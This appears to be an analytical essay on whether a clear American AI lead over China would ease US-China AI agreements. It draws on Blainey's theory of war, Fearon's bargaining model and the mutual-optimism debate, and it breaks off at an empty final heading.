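# Whether a Clear AI Power Asymmetry Makes International Agreement Easier to Reach

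## The claim and the terms of the question

American officials and analysts often argue that the United States will find it easier to reach an agreement with China on artificial intelligence (AI) if it is plainly ahead. Avcioglu (2026) reported from the May 2026 Trump-Xi summit in Beijing that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments could hold talks on AI because the United States was in the lead. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, set a stricter condition in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (September 2026), writing that China must first conclude that it cannot catch up.

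The reasoning resembles the historian Geoffrey Blainey's thesis that wars begin when states disagree about their relative strength and end when they agree on it. If the same is true of AI, a clear American lead would remove that disagreement and allow the two governments to settle.

People who make the claim have different mechanisms in mind. Some think a lead makes the leading country more willing to talk. In comments published in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said President Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more room to approve discussions. Bessent similarly doubted that Washington would be having these conversations if China led by as much.

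Others argue that a lead makes agreement easier through its effect on the trailing country. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He expected no stable treaty while the race was close, because either side could break out too easily and would gain too much by doing so. Once it was clear that the United States would win decisively, he argued, Washington should offer terms, and China would know that its only option was to accept them. McGuire's argument is also of this kind. The AI company Anthropic made a looser case in *2028* (2026), arguing that engagement with China on safety has the best prospects when the United States holds a large advantage. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter limits on the chips they can buy, so its argument matches its commercial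 interest.

A deal needs the consent of both countries, and the leader's confidence is different from the follower's resignation. Much of the dispute is about whether one country's lead can produce both at once.

### Frontier AI, AI leads and open-weight models

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which they run the model on large amounts of data using specialised chips and repeatedly adjust the numbers. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the American companies developing frontier models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot are among their Chinese competitors.

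An AI lead is how far one country's best systems are ahead of another's. Analysts usually measure it in months. An eight-month American lead means, roughly, that the best Chinese models today can do what the best American models could do eight months ago. McGuire used the eight-month figure in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which he wrote before the May summit. By September he put the lead at six months to a year. In May, Anthropic estimated it at at least several months and called all such estimates uncertain.

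Months are a convenient unit for measuring a lead, but how much a month matters depends on how fast the technology is improving. McGuire wrote that the capability of AI models, which he was discussing as hacking tools, doubles every four months. At that pace an eight-month lead is two doublings, or a factor of four, whereas the same lead in a slow-moving technology might hardly matter. Aschenbrenner thought that if AI systems began to speed up their own development, a lead of only months could decide the military balance.

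A lead in models is also distinct from a lead in chips. Developers need enormous computing power to train frontier models and run them for customers, and the United States uses export controls to restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. Anthropic cited an analysis of company plans in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. The two countries' best models are some months apart, so the American lead may seem larger to someone who looks at chips than to someone who looks at models. Neither comparison shows which country is adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and Anthropic allowed that faster adoption could outweigh a deficit in models.

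An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers can use it only through a service the developer controls. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), most American frontier models are closed, while China has pursued wide adoption of cheaper models that anyone can download. The article calls these models "open-source", a looser and more familiar term. Anthropic saw signs in May that Chinese laboratories were beginning to keep their best models to themselves.

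The difference affects what governments can promise each other. A user who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards, as Anthropic pointed out, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Two governments could agree to restrain the next release, but not one already on thousands of private machines.

### The argument in five premises

The claim sounds like a single idea, but it takes five premises to get from a lead to an agreement.

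1. Agreements fail when the two sides disagree about what will happen without one.
2. In AI, what will happen without an agreement depends on the two sides' relative strength.
3. Both sides can see a large lead, and both believe it.
4. Both sides also agree on where the lead is heading.
5. Once the two sides agree on relative strength, nothing else blocks a deal.

If all five are true, a large American lead should make a settlement with China easier to reach.

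Premise 1 concerns the no-deal outcome, which is what each side expects to get without an agreement. Between armed rivals that may be a war; in AI it may be a race without restraints. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney takes the logic from the political scientist James Fearon and illustrates it with two imaginary countries. Strongland has an 80 percent chance of beating Weakville. Both do better if Weakville hands over 80 percent of what they would have fought about, because both avoid the losses of fighting. But the bargain depends on both accepting the 80 percent estimate. If Weakville puts Strongland's chance at 50 percent, it will regard the demand as excessive.

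Premise 2 applies that logic to AI, but this step is less obvious than it looks. McGuire holds that both governments regard leadership in AI as a matter of national survival, and on that view the lead largely determines what each can expect from a race. But some of what people fear from AI has little to do with who is ahead. American companies have warned that humans could lose control of advanced models, and such an accident might harm the leader and the follower alike. China would also keep its nuclear weapons however far its AI models fell behind. The more the outcome without a deal depends on shared dangers or older kinds of power, the less either government can predict it from an AI lead.

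Premise 3 is the first to involve a large gap in strength, or asymmetry. Two countries that both knew they were equal would satisfy the first two premises just as well, and they would agree on what a race would bring. The advantage of a large lead over parity, on this reasoning, is that it should be harder to mistake. McGuire himself says that most of the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow came when the two were at rough parity. The case for asymmetry therefore depends on the gap being visible, and with AI it may not be. Delaney noted that analysts can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images but have far more trouble learning which algorithms run inside it.

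Premise 4 extends the agreement from the present to the future. A treaty runs for years, and a government that expects to be stronger in two years has reason to wait for better terms. Premise 5 rules out every other obstacle, including the commitment problem, which worried Delaney most. In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides would like fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Delaney had in mind a country that reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and becomes too strong for anyone to hold it to earlier promises.

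The remedy depends on which premise fails. If China cannot see the American lead or does not believe in it, better tests, more openness or effective espionage might help. If China sees the lead but does not trust the United States to keep its word, a more convincing demonstration of strength could make matters worse.

### Large, recognised and lasting leads

The term "clear lead" is often used without distinguishing the size of the lead, whether the two sides recognize it, and whether they expect it to last. Each of these can be present without the others, except that the two sides cannot expect a lead to last without recognizing it.

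A country can have a large lead in AI without its rival knowing it. Suppose an American laboratory trains a model far better than anything on sale and uses it only for its own research. Officials in Beijing, judging by the products American companies have released, would see an ordinary gap. Delaney expected such misjudgements to become more likely as developers keep their best models internal for longer.

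Recognition, or clarity, means that both sides hold the same estimate of relative strength and each knows the other does. Suppose the American and Chinese governments test each other's models, both find the American ones three months ahead, and each knows the other found the same, while China expects to close the gap within a year. That lead is fully recognised, but it is neither large nor lasting.

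Announcing a lead does not make rivals recognize it. When Trump wrote on social media in September 2026 that the United States was "leading China, and all others", he made his own estimate public, but that did not by itself change Xi Jinping's. Governments have reason to discount such statements, because every government would like its rivals to think it strong. Delaney recalled the story that the Soviet Union flew the same aircraft over a military parade twice so that foreign observers would overestimate the fleet. If the trick had worked, the observers and the Soviet leadership would have held different estimates, so the balance of power would have been less clear.

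The exception is a lasting lead. Both sides can expect a lead to continue only if both recognise that it exists. But the lead need not be large. The United States might stay two months ahead year after year, with both governments expecting its supply of chips to keep it there.

McGuire describes the American lead as clear and says Chinese leaders worry about falling further behind. Yet he thinks a deal is extremely unlikely at present, because China still believes it can overtake the United States. He wants to change that belief. He argued in the spring that much tighter export controls could stretch the lead from eight months to 18 or 24, and that China would probably come to see negotiations as being in its interest if it faced a wide and rapidly growing gap. Anthropic similarly wrote of locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Both proposals would enlarge the lead in the hope of making it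 look permanent, but a larger lead would not automatically convince China that it can't catch up.

### What the two countries could agree on

"An agreement on AI" can mean anything from a hotline between governments to a division of the world's future wealth. Most proposals fall into four types, listed below from least to most demanding.

The weakest is an incident hotline, which one government can use to warn the other or ask for an explanation when an AI system does something dangerous. The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set one up. It quoted the researcher Christopher LaRoche on the kind of case the hotline is for, in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) get into sensitive infrastructure in the other country, whose government has to work out whether this is an attack. Neither side gives up any capability by setting up a hotline,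 but they still have to settle details such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Two months later the hotline was not yet operating, according to the Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Shared testing practices require a little more, because each side gives away some knowledge. Bessent spoke in May of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and in November he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before their release. McGuire, who believes Beijing uses safety dialogues to seek access to American technology, would limit any such talks strictly to safety.

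Limits on development are a much bigger step. Governments would restrict how capable a system their laboratories may build, or how quickly. Each would have to accept a constraint on something it regards as vital, and would want verification, meaning a way to check that the other was complying. Such limits may also freeze the lead or allow the trailing country to close it. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), signatories' incentives may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next one. McGuire expects the Chinese government to treat any limit on its AI capabilities as a form of arms control, which it has long distrusted. Chan called an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

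The most ambitious type is a division of the gains, in which the two countries settle in advance who gets what from advanced AI. Under Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China, the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept safety rules and a ban on the spread of the technology. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a more literal division, in which the two countries agree on fixed shares of all future resources. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) Aschenbrenner would wait until the winner is obvious, whereas the Forethought deal must be made while neither country knows which of them would otherwise dominate.

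A settlement here means an agreement that restrains or divides what AI brings. Limits on development and a division of the gains qualify, but a hotline and an exchange of testing methods do not, because they leave the competition as it was. Bessent was talking about these more modest agreements when he credited the American lead, and McGuire was talking about limits when he said that China must first give up hope of catching up. Both may be right, and a working hotline would be poor evidence that a treaty is near.

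The five premises also matter more for some of the four types of agreement than for others. A government benefits from a warning about a runaway AI agent whether it is ahead or behind, so two countries could disagree completely about their relative strength and still want a hotline. With limits on development, the trailing country has to decide whether it is giving up a race it might have won, so its view of the lead becomes central. When countries divide the gains, their relative strength largely determines the shares. But a country whose lead is known to be overwhelming may see little reason to share at all, which would count against the claim.

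## Blainey's thesis on the causes of war

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey developed his account of war at the University of Melbourne in the late 1960s, when his students, divided over the Vietnam War, asked him to lecture on the causes of war. According to Rationale Magazine's *Blainey's 'quiet classic' on war and peace*, he agreed on condition that the class not discuss Vietnam. The lectures led to *The Causes of War*, a survey of international wars since 1700, which he published in 1973 and has revised several times, most recently in 2025.

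### War as a dispute about measurement

Blainey thought historians had paid too much attention to how wars begin and too little to how they end. When a war ends, two governments that could not negotiate a few years earlier manage to do so. Their quarrel may be as bitter as before, but both have learned from the fighting which is stronger. He concluded that they had gone to war because they disagreed about this. "War is a dispute about the measurement of power," he wrote, and peace lasts as long as the parties accept the same measurement.

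Blainey compared diplomats to merchants who trade in borders, spheres of influence and commercial concessions. The terms a government will accept depend on how strong it believes it is. If two governments each believe they are the stronger, their terms may be too far apart for any deal, as Blainey thought happened between Russia and Japan in 1904. Trade statistics show when a country is living beyond its means, but diplomacy has no such figures, so a government can overestimate its strength for years without consequence until a rival insists on war.

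Blainey's explanation rests on what leaders believe about relative power, whether or not they are right. His examples include eighteenth-century kingdoms weakened by a new ruler or a revolt. Rivals saw the weakness and raised their demands, but the kingdoms' own leaders refused to believe it and bargained as before, so each side expected to win.

He listed seven factors that leaders weigh when they judge their prospects:

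1. military strength, and the ability to use it in the likely theatre of war
2. how outside countries would behave
3. unity or discord at home and in the enemy's country
4. how well people remember the suffering of earlier wars
5. prosperity, and the ability to pay for the kind of war they expect
6. nationalism and ideology
7. the personality and mental qualities of the leaders who decide

In the 2025 edition, Blainey added an eighth factor, intelligence and counterintelligence. *Blainey's "The causes of war"* (Ned K., 2026) lists all eight. No factor always favours war or always favours peace, and Blainey thought the combination determined which would result.

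Only the first factor is about weapons, and it also includes the ability to use them in a particular place. An AI lead would count under that factor and perhaps under prosperity. Leaders in Beijing could accept that American models were better and still think China had more reliable friends, a more united public or more patience, and so disagree with Washington about which country was stronger.

### Decisive wars and the balance of power

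An old theory of international relations holds that an even balance of power keeps the peace, because no country can be sure of winning a war. Blainey thought its supporters had looked for evidence at the wrong time, because before a war, estimates of strength conflict and nobody can check them. The result is clear after a war, so he compared how wars ended with how long the following peace lasted.

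Wars in the eighteenth century tended to end in deadlock, and the peace that followed tended to be short. The War of the Austrian Succession began within five years of the War of the Polish Succession. It lasted eight years and ended in 1748 with a treaty that mostly restored the prewar position. The Seven Years War began eight years later. Britain won that war at sea and overseas, and its peace with France lasted fifteen years. The Peace of Amiens of 1802 left France dominant on the continent and Britain dominant at sea. It did not settle which was stronger, and it lasted little more than a year.

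Blainey then listed the general European wars with the most decisive outcomes, which ended in 1815, 1871, 1918 and 1945. Power was extremely unequal at the end of each war, and he wrote that these endings began perhaps the most pronounced periods of peace in Europe for three centuries or more. He concluded that, contrary to the traditional theory, clear preponderance promotes peace. He did not claim that decisive victory was the only cause of a long peace, or that it always produced one.

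The First World War fits awkwardly on the list, since Germany and France were fighting again 21 years after it ended. Blainey argues that Germany was weak throughout the 1920s, when differences could be settled, and that its rearmament in the 1930s brought back conflicting estimates of relative strength. Two writers who admire him classify the war differently. Lehmann, in *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the 2025 edition, calls Germany's defeat indecisive and treats the Second World War as the result. Sharon (1996), in *The Merchants of Mesopotamia and the Causes of the Persian Gulf War*, takes a similar view. If readers judge whether a victory was decisive by how long the peace lasted, decisive victories will always appear to produce long periods of peace.

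The contrast between the two centuries also has a competing explanation. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) describes nearly the same pattern, with frequent wars of attrition before 1789 and fewer, shorter and more decisive wars between 1815 and 1914. It relates this pattern to the relative advantage of attack over defence. As attack grows stronger, the range of possible outcomes widens, which can favour peace. A government that might lose everything in one campaign has reason to avoid war, whether or not it agrees with its rival about the odds.

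Blainey argues against the balance of power by claiming that governments stay at peace when they agree about their relative strength, and that they are more likely to agree when their strength is very unequal. Only the first claim is his core thesis. He insisted that the actual distribution of power mattered less than leaders' beliefs about it, and his formula for peace was an "agreed preponderance".

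Either half of that formula can occur without the other. The weakened kingdoms of the eighteenth century were inferior to their rivals and went to war because they would not admit it. Equal powers can also agree, since both can believe that they would not win a war. According to a reviewer for the Hoover Institution, Blainey's chapter on nuclear weapons expected peace to continue as long as no superpower believed it could win by using its arsenal.

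A decisive war makes one side much stronger and also proves it to both, so it is impossible to tell from the lengths of past peaces whether the inequality or the proof matters. An AI lead would create the inequality without proving it to both sides. Blainey called war the one convincing way to measure power. He quoted the sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued in 1904 that exact knowledge of comparative strength was the best way to prevent a war, but that often only the war could provide it.

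### The 1991 Gulf War

Patrick Sharon, then a US Army major, set out to show that Blainey's theory explains the Gulf War. Iraq ended its eight-year war with Iran with a very large army and heavy debts, some owed to Kuwait. Its leader, Saddam Hussein, accused Kuwait of holding down oil prices and taking too much from a field on their border. He invaded in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove his army out early in 1991.

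Sharon went through the seven factors in turn. Saddam had one of the largest armies in the world and thought it dominated the region. He doubted that the United States would fight. In July 1990 he told the American ambassador, April Glaspie, that her country could not accept heavy casualties in a fight for Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. He seems to have expected Moscow's interest in the region to restrain the United States, although the collapse of communism in Europe had already changed what Moscow would do. President George H. W. Bush had a rebuilt military that had recovered from the Vietnam War, and he assembled a coalition and won a vote in Congress.

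The economic factor fits badly, because Blainey had found that most wars begin in times of prosperity and Iraq was in economic distress. Sharon accepted this as an exception and counted the case as a success overall. But a single war whose outcome he already knew is weak support, and with seven factors to choose from, most wars would fit reasonably well. His best evidence is the conversation with Glaspie, because it took place before the invasion and Saddam's own words show him misjudging the United States.

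He mainly misjudged American willingness to fight. Iraq's attack on Kuwait raises the same difficulty. Kuwait was tiny and Iraq's superiority was obvious, so on a simple reading of Blainey, Kuwait should have made concessions. According to Sharon, the Kuwaitis took the quarrel much less seriously than Iraq did. They may have counted on outside protection or thought Saddam was bluffing. Blainey's second factor covers outside protection, but in either case the two governments could have agreed on the size of each other's armies and still gone to war.

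### Ukraine

The 2025 edition covers the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Blainey found excessive optimism at the start of most wars. Lehmann's example is Vladimir Putin, who called his invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 a "special military operation", as if it would take weeks. Dyer (2026), in *The threat of global war*, wrote that Putin had promised a war of less than a week with no serious Western response, and that after four years Russia had still not conquered the country. Within days of the invasion, the blog Jane Takes On History applied Blainey's list to Putin, writing that he had judged Ukraine's army weak, expected other countries to stay out and thought Ukrainians might not fully support their leaders.

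American officials had made a similar estimate. The Bulwark's *Why War Still Surprises* reports that General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress shortly before the invasion that Kyiv would fall within 72 hours. He expected 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian battle deaths. Washington and Moscow largely agreed about relative strength, and both were wrong.

Their agreement could not prevent the war because Ukraine, which had to decide whether to give way, was not part of it. McGuire's and Anthropic's estimates of the AI lead also come from only one side.

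The war in Ukraine also tests Blainey's idea that fighting measures power. More than four years of fighting have not brought the two sides to agree on their relative power. His theory allows for this, since the deadlocked wars of the eighteenth century did not produce agreement either, but he offers no way to tell in advance whether a war will produce it or how long that will take.

### Circularity and other objections

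Blainey mocked the explanation that a breakdown in diplomacy leads to war. He wrote that it was like explaining spring by the end of winter, "a description masquerading as an explanation". A sceptic could make the same complaint about his own theory. If the only sign that two governments disagreed about their relative strength is that they fought, no war could count against the theory. Blainey admitted that outsiders have trouble measuring governments' estimates of their relative strength, although he was sure that ministers and diplomats had them clearly in mind.

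The theory can be tested with evidence of what leaders thought before the fighting started, such as the Glaspie conversation. Lehmann credits Blainey with using explicit contemporary documents for 1914, which show leaders who knew what they were doing and thought they could calculate the result. Where such records exist, a historian could in principle find that both sides expected the same outcome and fought anyway, which would count against the theory.

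Even good records of wars leave out the disputes that ended peacefully. The Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* claims that for every war a thousand others have been averted. The figure is rhetorical, but compromise is clearly far more common than war. Some of the governments that stayed at peace must also have disagreed about their relative strength. Blainey himself notes that Prussia and Afghanistan probably had contradictory estimates in the nineteenth century, which did not matter because they had so little to do with each other. When his book first appeared, Kirkus Reviews (1973) predicted that his method of examples and counter-examples would be criticized. A proper test of his thesis needs data on years of peace as well as wars, and political scientists have since collected both.

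Arguments about AI can be circular in the same way. An analyst might take the lack of a treaty as proof that Beijing still hopes to overtake the United States, then use that hope to explain why there is no treaty, without learning anything about what Chinese leaders believe.

Another difficulty is that weaker countries sometimes fight when they expect to lose. Ukraine's leaders may have rated their chances higher than Putin did, or they may have expected to lose and still preferred war to submission. Blainey could reply that his measure of strength includes the help a country expects from others, so Poland in 1939, with guarantees from Britain and France, could think itself stronger than its army alone would suggest. He could also reply that a weak country may expect to do enough damage that its enemy decides victory is not worth it. But the more things count as strength, the easier it is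 to find a disagreement about strength behind every war, and the thesis becomes circular again. Blainey also noted that a government may refuse to yield because yielding would weaken its hold on power at home, a motive that does not depend on the odds of winning.

In Blainey's account, agreement about relative strength is firmest on the day a war ends. It then weakens, and rarely lasts a generation, because memories fade, new leaders blame the old ones for the defeat, and economies and technologies change. This counts against the possibility that peace produces the agreement, with neighbours who have not fought for decades seeming to share an estimate because they have stopped asking who would win. If peace produced the agreement, it should grow stronger with time.

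However, a third factor may produce both the agreement and the peace. Lehmann says the defeats of 1945 left Germany and Japan exceptionally averse to war even 80 years later. This change in what the two countries wanted could have kept them peaceful even if they had come to overrate their strength.

Blainey says little about what countries want, but he accepts that aims contribute to war. He objects to theories that ignore the means of achieving those aims, and he thinks war is likely only when two countries disagree deeply on a vital issue. It is therefore slightly unfair for the Hoover reviewer to say that he regards the motives of states as unimportant, or for one reader of the Jane Takes On History post to complain that his list covers the costs of war and leaves out the gains. However, Blainey does not explain what makes an issue vital, or what happens when the stronger side demands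 something the weaker cannot survive giving up.

If Chinese leaders accepted that the United States was far ahead in AI, they would know that their bargaining position was poor, but not whether Washington wanted limits on dangerous models or the end of Communist Party rule. Aschenbrenner's proposed offer to China included a promise not to interfere in its affairs. Blainey's theory doesn't explain why a winner whose superiority everyone accepted would need to make such a promise.

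## How disagreement about strength blocks a bargain

Blainey compared diplomats to merchants, who sometimes ask for more than anyone will pay. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, worked out when this happens between two states. He started from the puzzle behind Delaney's example, that states go to war even though both would do better to accept the same result without fighting. Each government may have expected to gain from the war, but that does not explain it, because a settlement could have given both the same gains without the losses of fighting. An explanation has to show what kept them from reaching that settlement.

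### The bargaining range

Suppose countries A and B are in dispute over a good worth 1, such as all the territory between them, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A believes it would win with probability pA, while B puts A's chance of winning at pB. Fighting would cost A cA and B cB, in the same units as the good. These costs depend on both the damage a country expects and how much it values the good, so a country that cares little about the good can have high costs even if it expects few casualties.

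From a war A expects pA − cA, and it will turn down any smaller share. B expects 1 − pB − cB, so the most it will let A have is pB + cB. A deal is possible only if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum:

pA − cA ≤ pB + cB

which is the same as

pA − pB ≤ cA + cB

The left side of the second line is the size of the disagreement, and the right side is the combined cost of fighting. If the disagreement is larger than the cost, no division satisfies both countries. If it is smaller, any division between pA − cA and pB + cB satisfies both, and this is the bargaining range. The table gives four cases in which fighting costs each country 0.1.

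| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

The first row uses the estimates from Delaney's story of Strongland and Weakville. Their disagreement of 0.3 exceeds their combined cost of 0.2, so they cannot settle.

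A deal is possible in the second and third rows because the two countries agree on their relative strength. One pair is very unequal and the other is evenly matched, but both bargaining ranges are 0.2 wide. Inequality shifts the range in the stronger country's favor without widening it.

A very large advantage narrows the range of acceptable deals. If both countries are certain that A would win, A will accept no less than 0.9 of the good, and B cannot concede more than all of it. The range therefore runs from 0.9 to 1, which is half as wide. A would give up at most a tenth of the good, the same amount it would lose by fighting.

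In the last row, each country rates its own chances lower than its rival does. The bargaining range is 0.5 wide, and an accurate measurement of strength would shrink it. Clear information about strength helps two overconfident governments reach a deal, but it may leave less room for one between two governments that both fear they are losing.

Fearon illustrated the same logic with two players who can split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, and both prefer any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. If each is sure of winning, each holds out for at least $80, and no split can satisfy both.

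The derivation assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's survival and that what they are bargaining over can be divided. Fearon doubted that indivisible goods cause many wars, because states can add money or concessions on other matters. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war with Spain. Even if the first country to build superintelligence takes everything, the uses of its power can still be divided, and Forethought's fixed shares of future resources are an attempt to do so.

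### Why governments do not simply reveal their strength

If conflicting estimates of strength block a bargain, the two governments could compare what they know. Fearon argued that fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate. Blainey had blamed disagreement largely on nationalist moods and wishful thinking, but fully rational governments would disagree only if one knew something the other did not, such as a secret weapon, a war plan, an ally's promise or the public's patience. Each government knows that the other has secrets, and both could avoid the losses of a war by sharing them.

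Governments don't reveal their real strength because each wants the best terms. A weak government gains by seeming strong, and a strong one may prefer to hide its strength so that its rival does not prepare. In Fearon's model, an announcement has no effect if a government loses nothing by making it. Whatever its real strength, a government would make the announcement that led its rival to demand the least, so the rival would learn nothing from it.

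In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders expected such a warning whether or not Russia meant it. Three days earlier Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the German foreign office, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows the same problem with military strength. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. That puts the disagreement in the formula at nearly 0.5, so a deal would have been possible only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting were worth about half the prize.

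Japan had better information than Russia. Its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their army. Most historians think Japan's leaders would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan claimed about its troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

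An AI developer would face a similar trade-off. Suppose American officials wanted to prove to China that an unreleased model was exceptionally good at hacking. The most convincing way would be to reveal weaknesses it had found in Chinese systems, but China would then repair them.

A signal is more persuasive if a weaker government would not want to send it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and stationing forces abroad. Some of these signals are convincing because they create a real risk of war, so a government may have to raise that risk to reveal its strength.

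Governments may also create the uncertainty themselves. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* models two states that start with no private information. Before bargaining, each decides how much to invest in its military and has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about the amount, even though this can lead to war. If the same is true of AI, two governments that agree about today's lead still have reason to hide what they build next.

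Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, is less pessimistic and gives examples of leaders who found credible ways to reveal their capabilities without losing much by it. During difficult negotiations in 1887, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria, and Russia accepted his terms. Showing the treaty did Germany little harm because Austria remained its ally afterward, whereas the Japanese war plan of 1904 would have lost much of its value if revealed. Similarly, a country would lose more by revealing a new AI training method than by revealing how many chips it has.

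Fearon pointed out that two governments could still fight even if both revealed their strength completely. Suppose both put A's chance of winning at 0.5, and A's own costs are 0.1, but A does not know whether B's costs are 0.1 or 0.3. B would concede 0.6 of the stakes if its costs are 0.1 and 0.8 if they are 0.3. If A thinks 0.3 is more likely, it does better to demand 0.8, but this leads to war if B's costs are really 0.1. Fearon concluded that Blainey was wrong to treat disagreement about relative power as necessary for war. He also thought an expected power shift could cause a war between states that agree on the balance of power. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree on the size of the AI lead and still misjudge how much the other would risk to avoid giving way.

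### How fighting brings estimates together

Governments that do not believe each other's claims about their strength may believe the results of battles. Fearon suggested that a rising state might seek a war to prove that it was stronger than others thought, and that a state in apparent decline might fight for the same reason.

Scholars have used the same idea to explain how wars end. The economist Donald Wittman argued in 1979 that wars continue because the two sides estimate their chances of victory from different information, and R. Harrison Wagner built on this in 2000. According to the summary in Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War*, countries fight until their estimates converge, and then they can agree on a settlement that both prefer to more fighting.

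Under Branislav Slantchev's "principle of convergence" (2003), fighting stops being useful once neither side can learn more from it, so a government may settle long before it expects to be defeated. In his model, governments learn both from battles and from the offers each side makes and refuses. A bluffer can manipulate an offer but not the outcome of a battle.

The two sides can settle once the gap between their estimates is no larger than their combined costs of fighting on. If the rest of the war would cost each side 0.1, a disagreement of 0.3 has to shrink only to 0.2. Past costs don't count, because neither side can recover them by settling. Blainey left open how long a war takes to produce agreement. Part of the answer is that it depends on how far apart the governments were at the start and how much they learn from each battle.

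An AI race reveals less than a war about which country is stronger, because it has nothing quite like a battle. When an American company releases a model, officials in both countries can test it and see what the company could do when it trained the model. But they do not see the models that companies keep for themselves, and the two countries could race for years without any event that directly tests one against the other.

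### The dispute over mutual optimism

Mutual optimism means that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent (pA > pB in the notation used here). In 2007, Fey and Ramsay argued that mutual optimism cannot cause a war between rational governments, at least if either could always choose to settle.

A dice game illustrates the idea. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, since it beats three numbers and loses to two. But Bob would not agree to play with a 3 or lower, so if he is willing, her 4 can at best tie. Both players can work this out, so neither plays with a 4. The same reasoning then rules out a 5. If they played only with sixes, they would always tie and lose the fee, so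 they never play.

Alice can learn something about Bob's number from his willingness to play. Fey and Ramsay thought that governments should learn from a rival's willingness to fight in the same way. Each government should conclude that it has overrated itself or underrated its enemy, and these inferences lead to a peaceful settlement. Fey and Ramsay extended the result to leaders who process information imperfectly.

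Fey and Ramsay's proof that mutual optimism cannot cause war assumes that war happens only if both sides stand firm, and that either side can turn to a settlement procedure instead. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar objected that these assumptions themselves rule out war. Under them, a government that likes the present arrangement can prolong the talks forever without conceding anything, and its rival can never fight, even if it would do better by fighting.

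Slantchev and Tarar used a more standard model. One country makes a single offer to a dissatisfied rival without knowing whether the rival is strong or weak, and they go to war if the rival refuses. Suppose a strong rival would win with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.5, and fighting costs each side 0.1. An offer of 0.7 satisfies even a strong rival and guarantees peace, while an offer of 0.4 satisfies only a weak one.

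The country offers the larger share only if it is confident enough that the rival is strong. The threshold is the difference between the two probabilities, divided by that difference plus the combined costs. Here it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. If the country puts the probability of a strong rival below 0.6, it does better to gamble on the low offer, which a strong rival refuses, leading to war. Slantchev and Tarar call the first country optimistic when its estimate is below the threshold, and the rival optimistic when it is strong. War happens if and only if both are optimistic.

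This example also shows a limit of the bargaining-range formula. Suppose the country thinks there is a 55 percent chance that its rival is strong, and the rival really is. The country's average estimate of the rival's chance of winning is 0.665, which is 0.135 below the true value. That gap is smaller than the combined costs of 0.2, so both would prefer a division that gave the rival 0.72 to a war. The country still offers 0.4, because the rival might be weak and accept it. A deal can therefore fail even when the formula shows that one is possible, because a government may risk losing it to get better terms.

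The dispute is partly about the word "optimistic", which is an odd description of a country that thinks its rival is probably strong. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, found that if either side can start a war on its own, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other.

Slantchev and Tarar seem to be right about what real governments can do. Ukraine could not have stopped the invasion of February 2022 by asking for more talks. Likewise, a government that wants to negotiate during an AI race cannot make its rival stop training models. But the inference in the dice game is useful even if war is possible. If China keeps investing heavily after Washington has announced that it is ahead, American officials should ask whether Beijing knows something they do not.

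### When the division of benefits matches power

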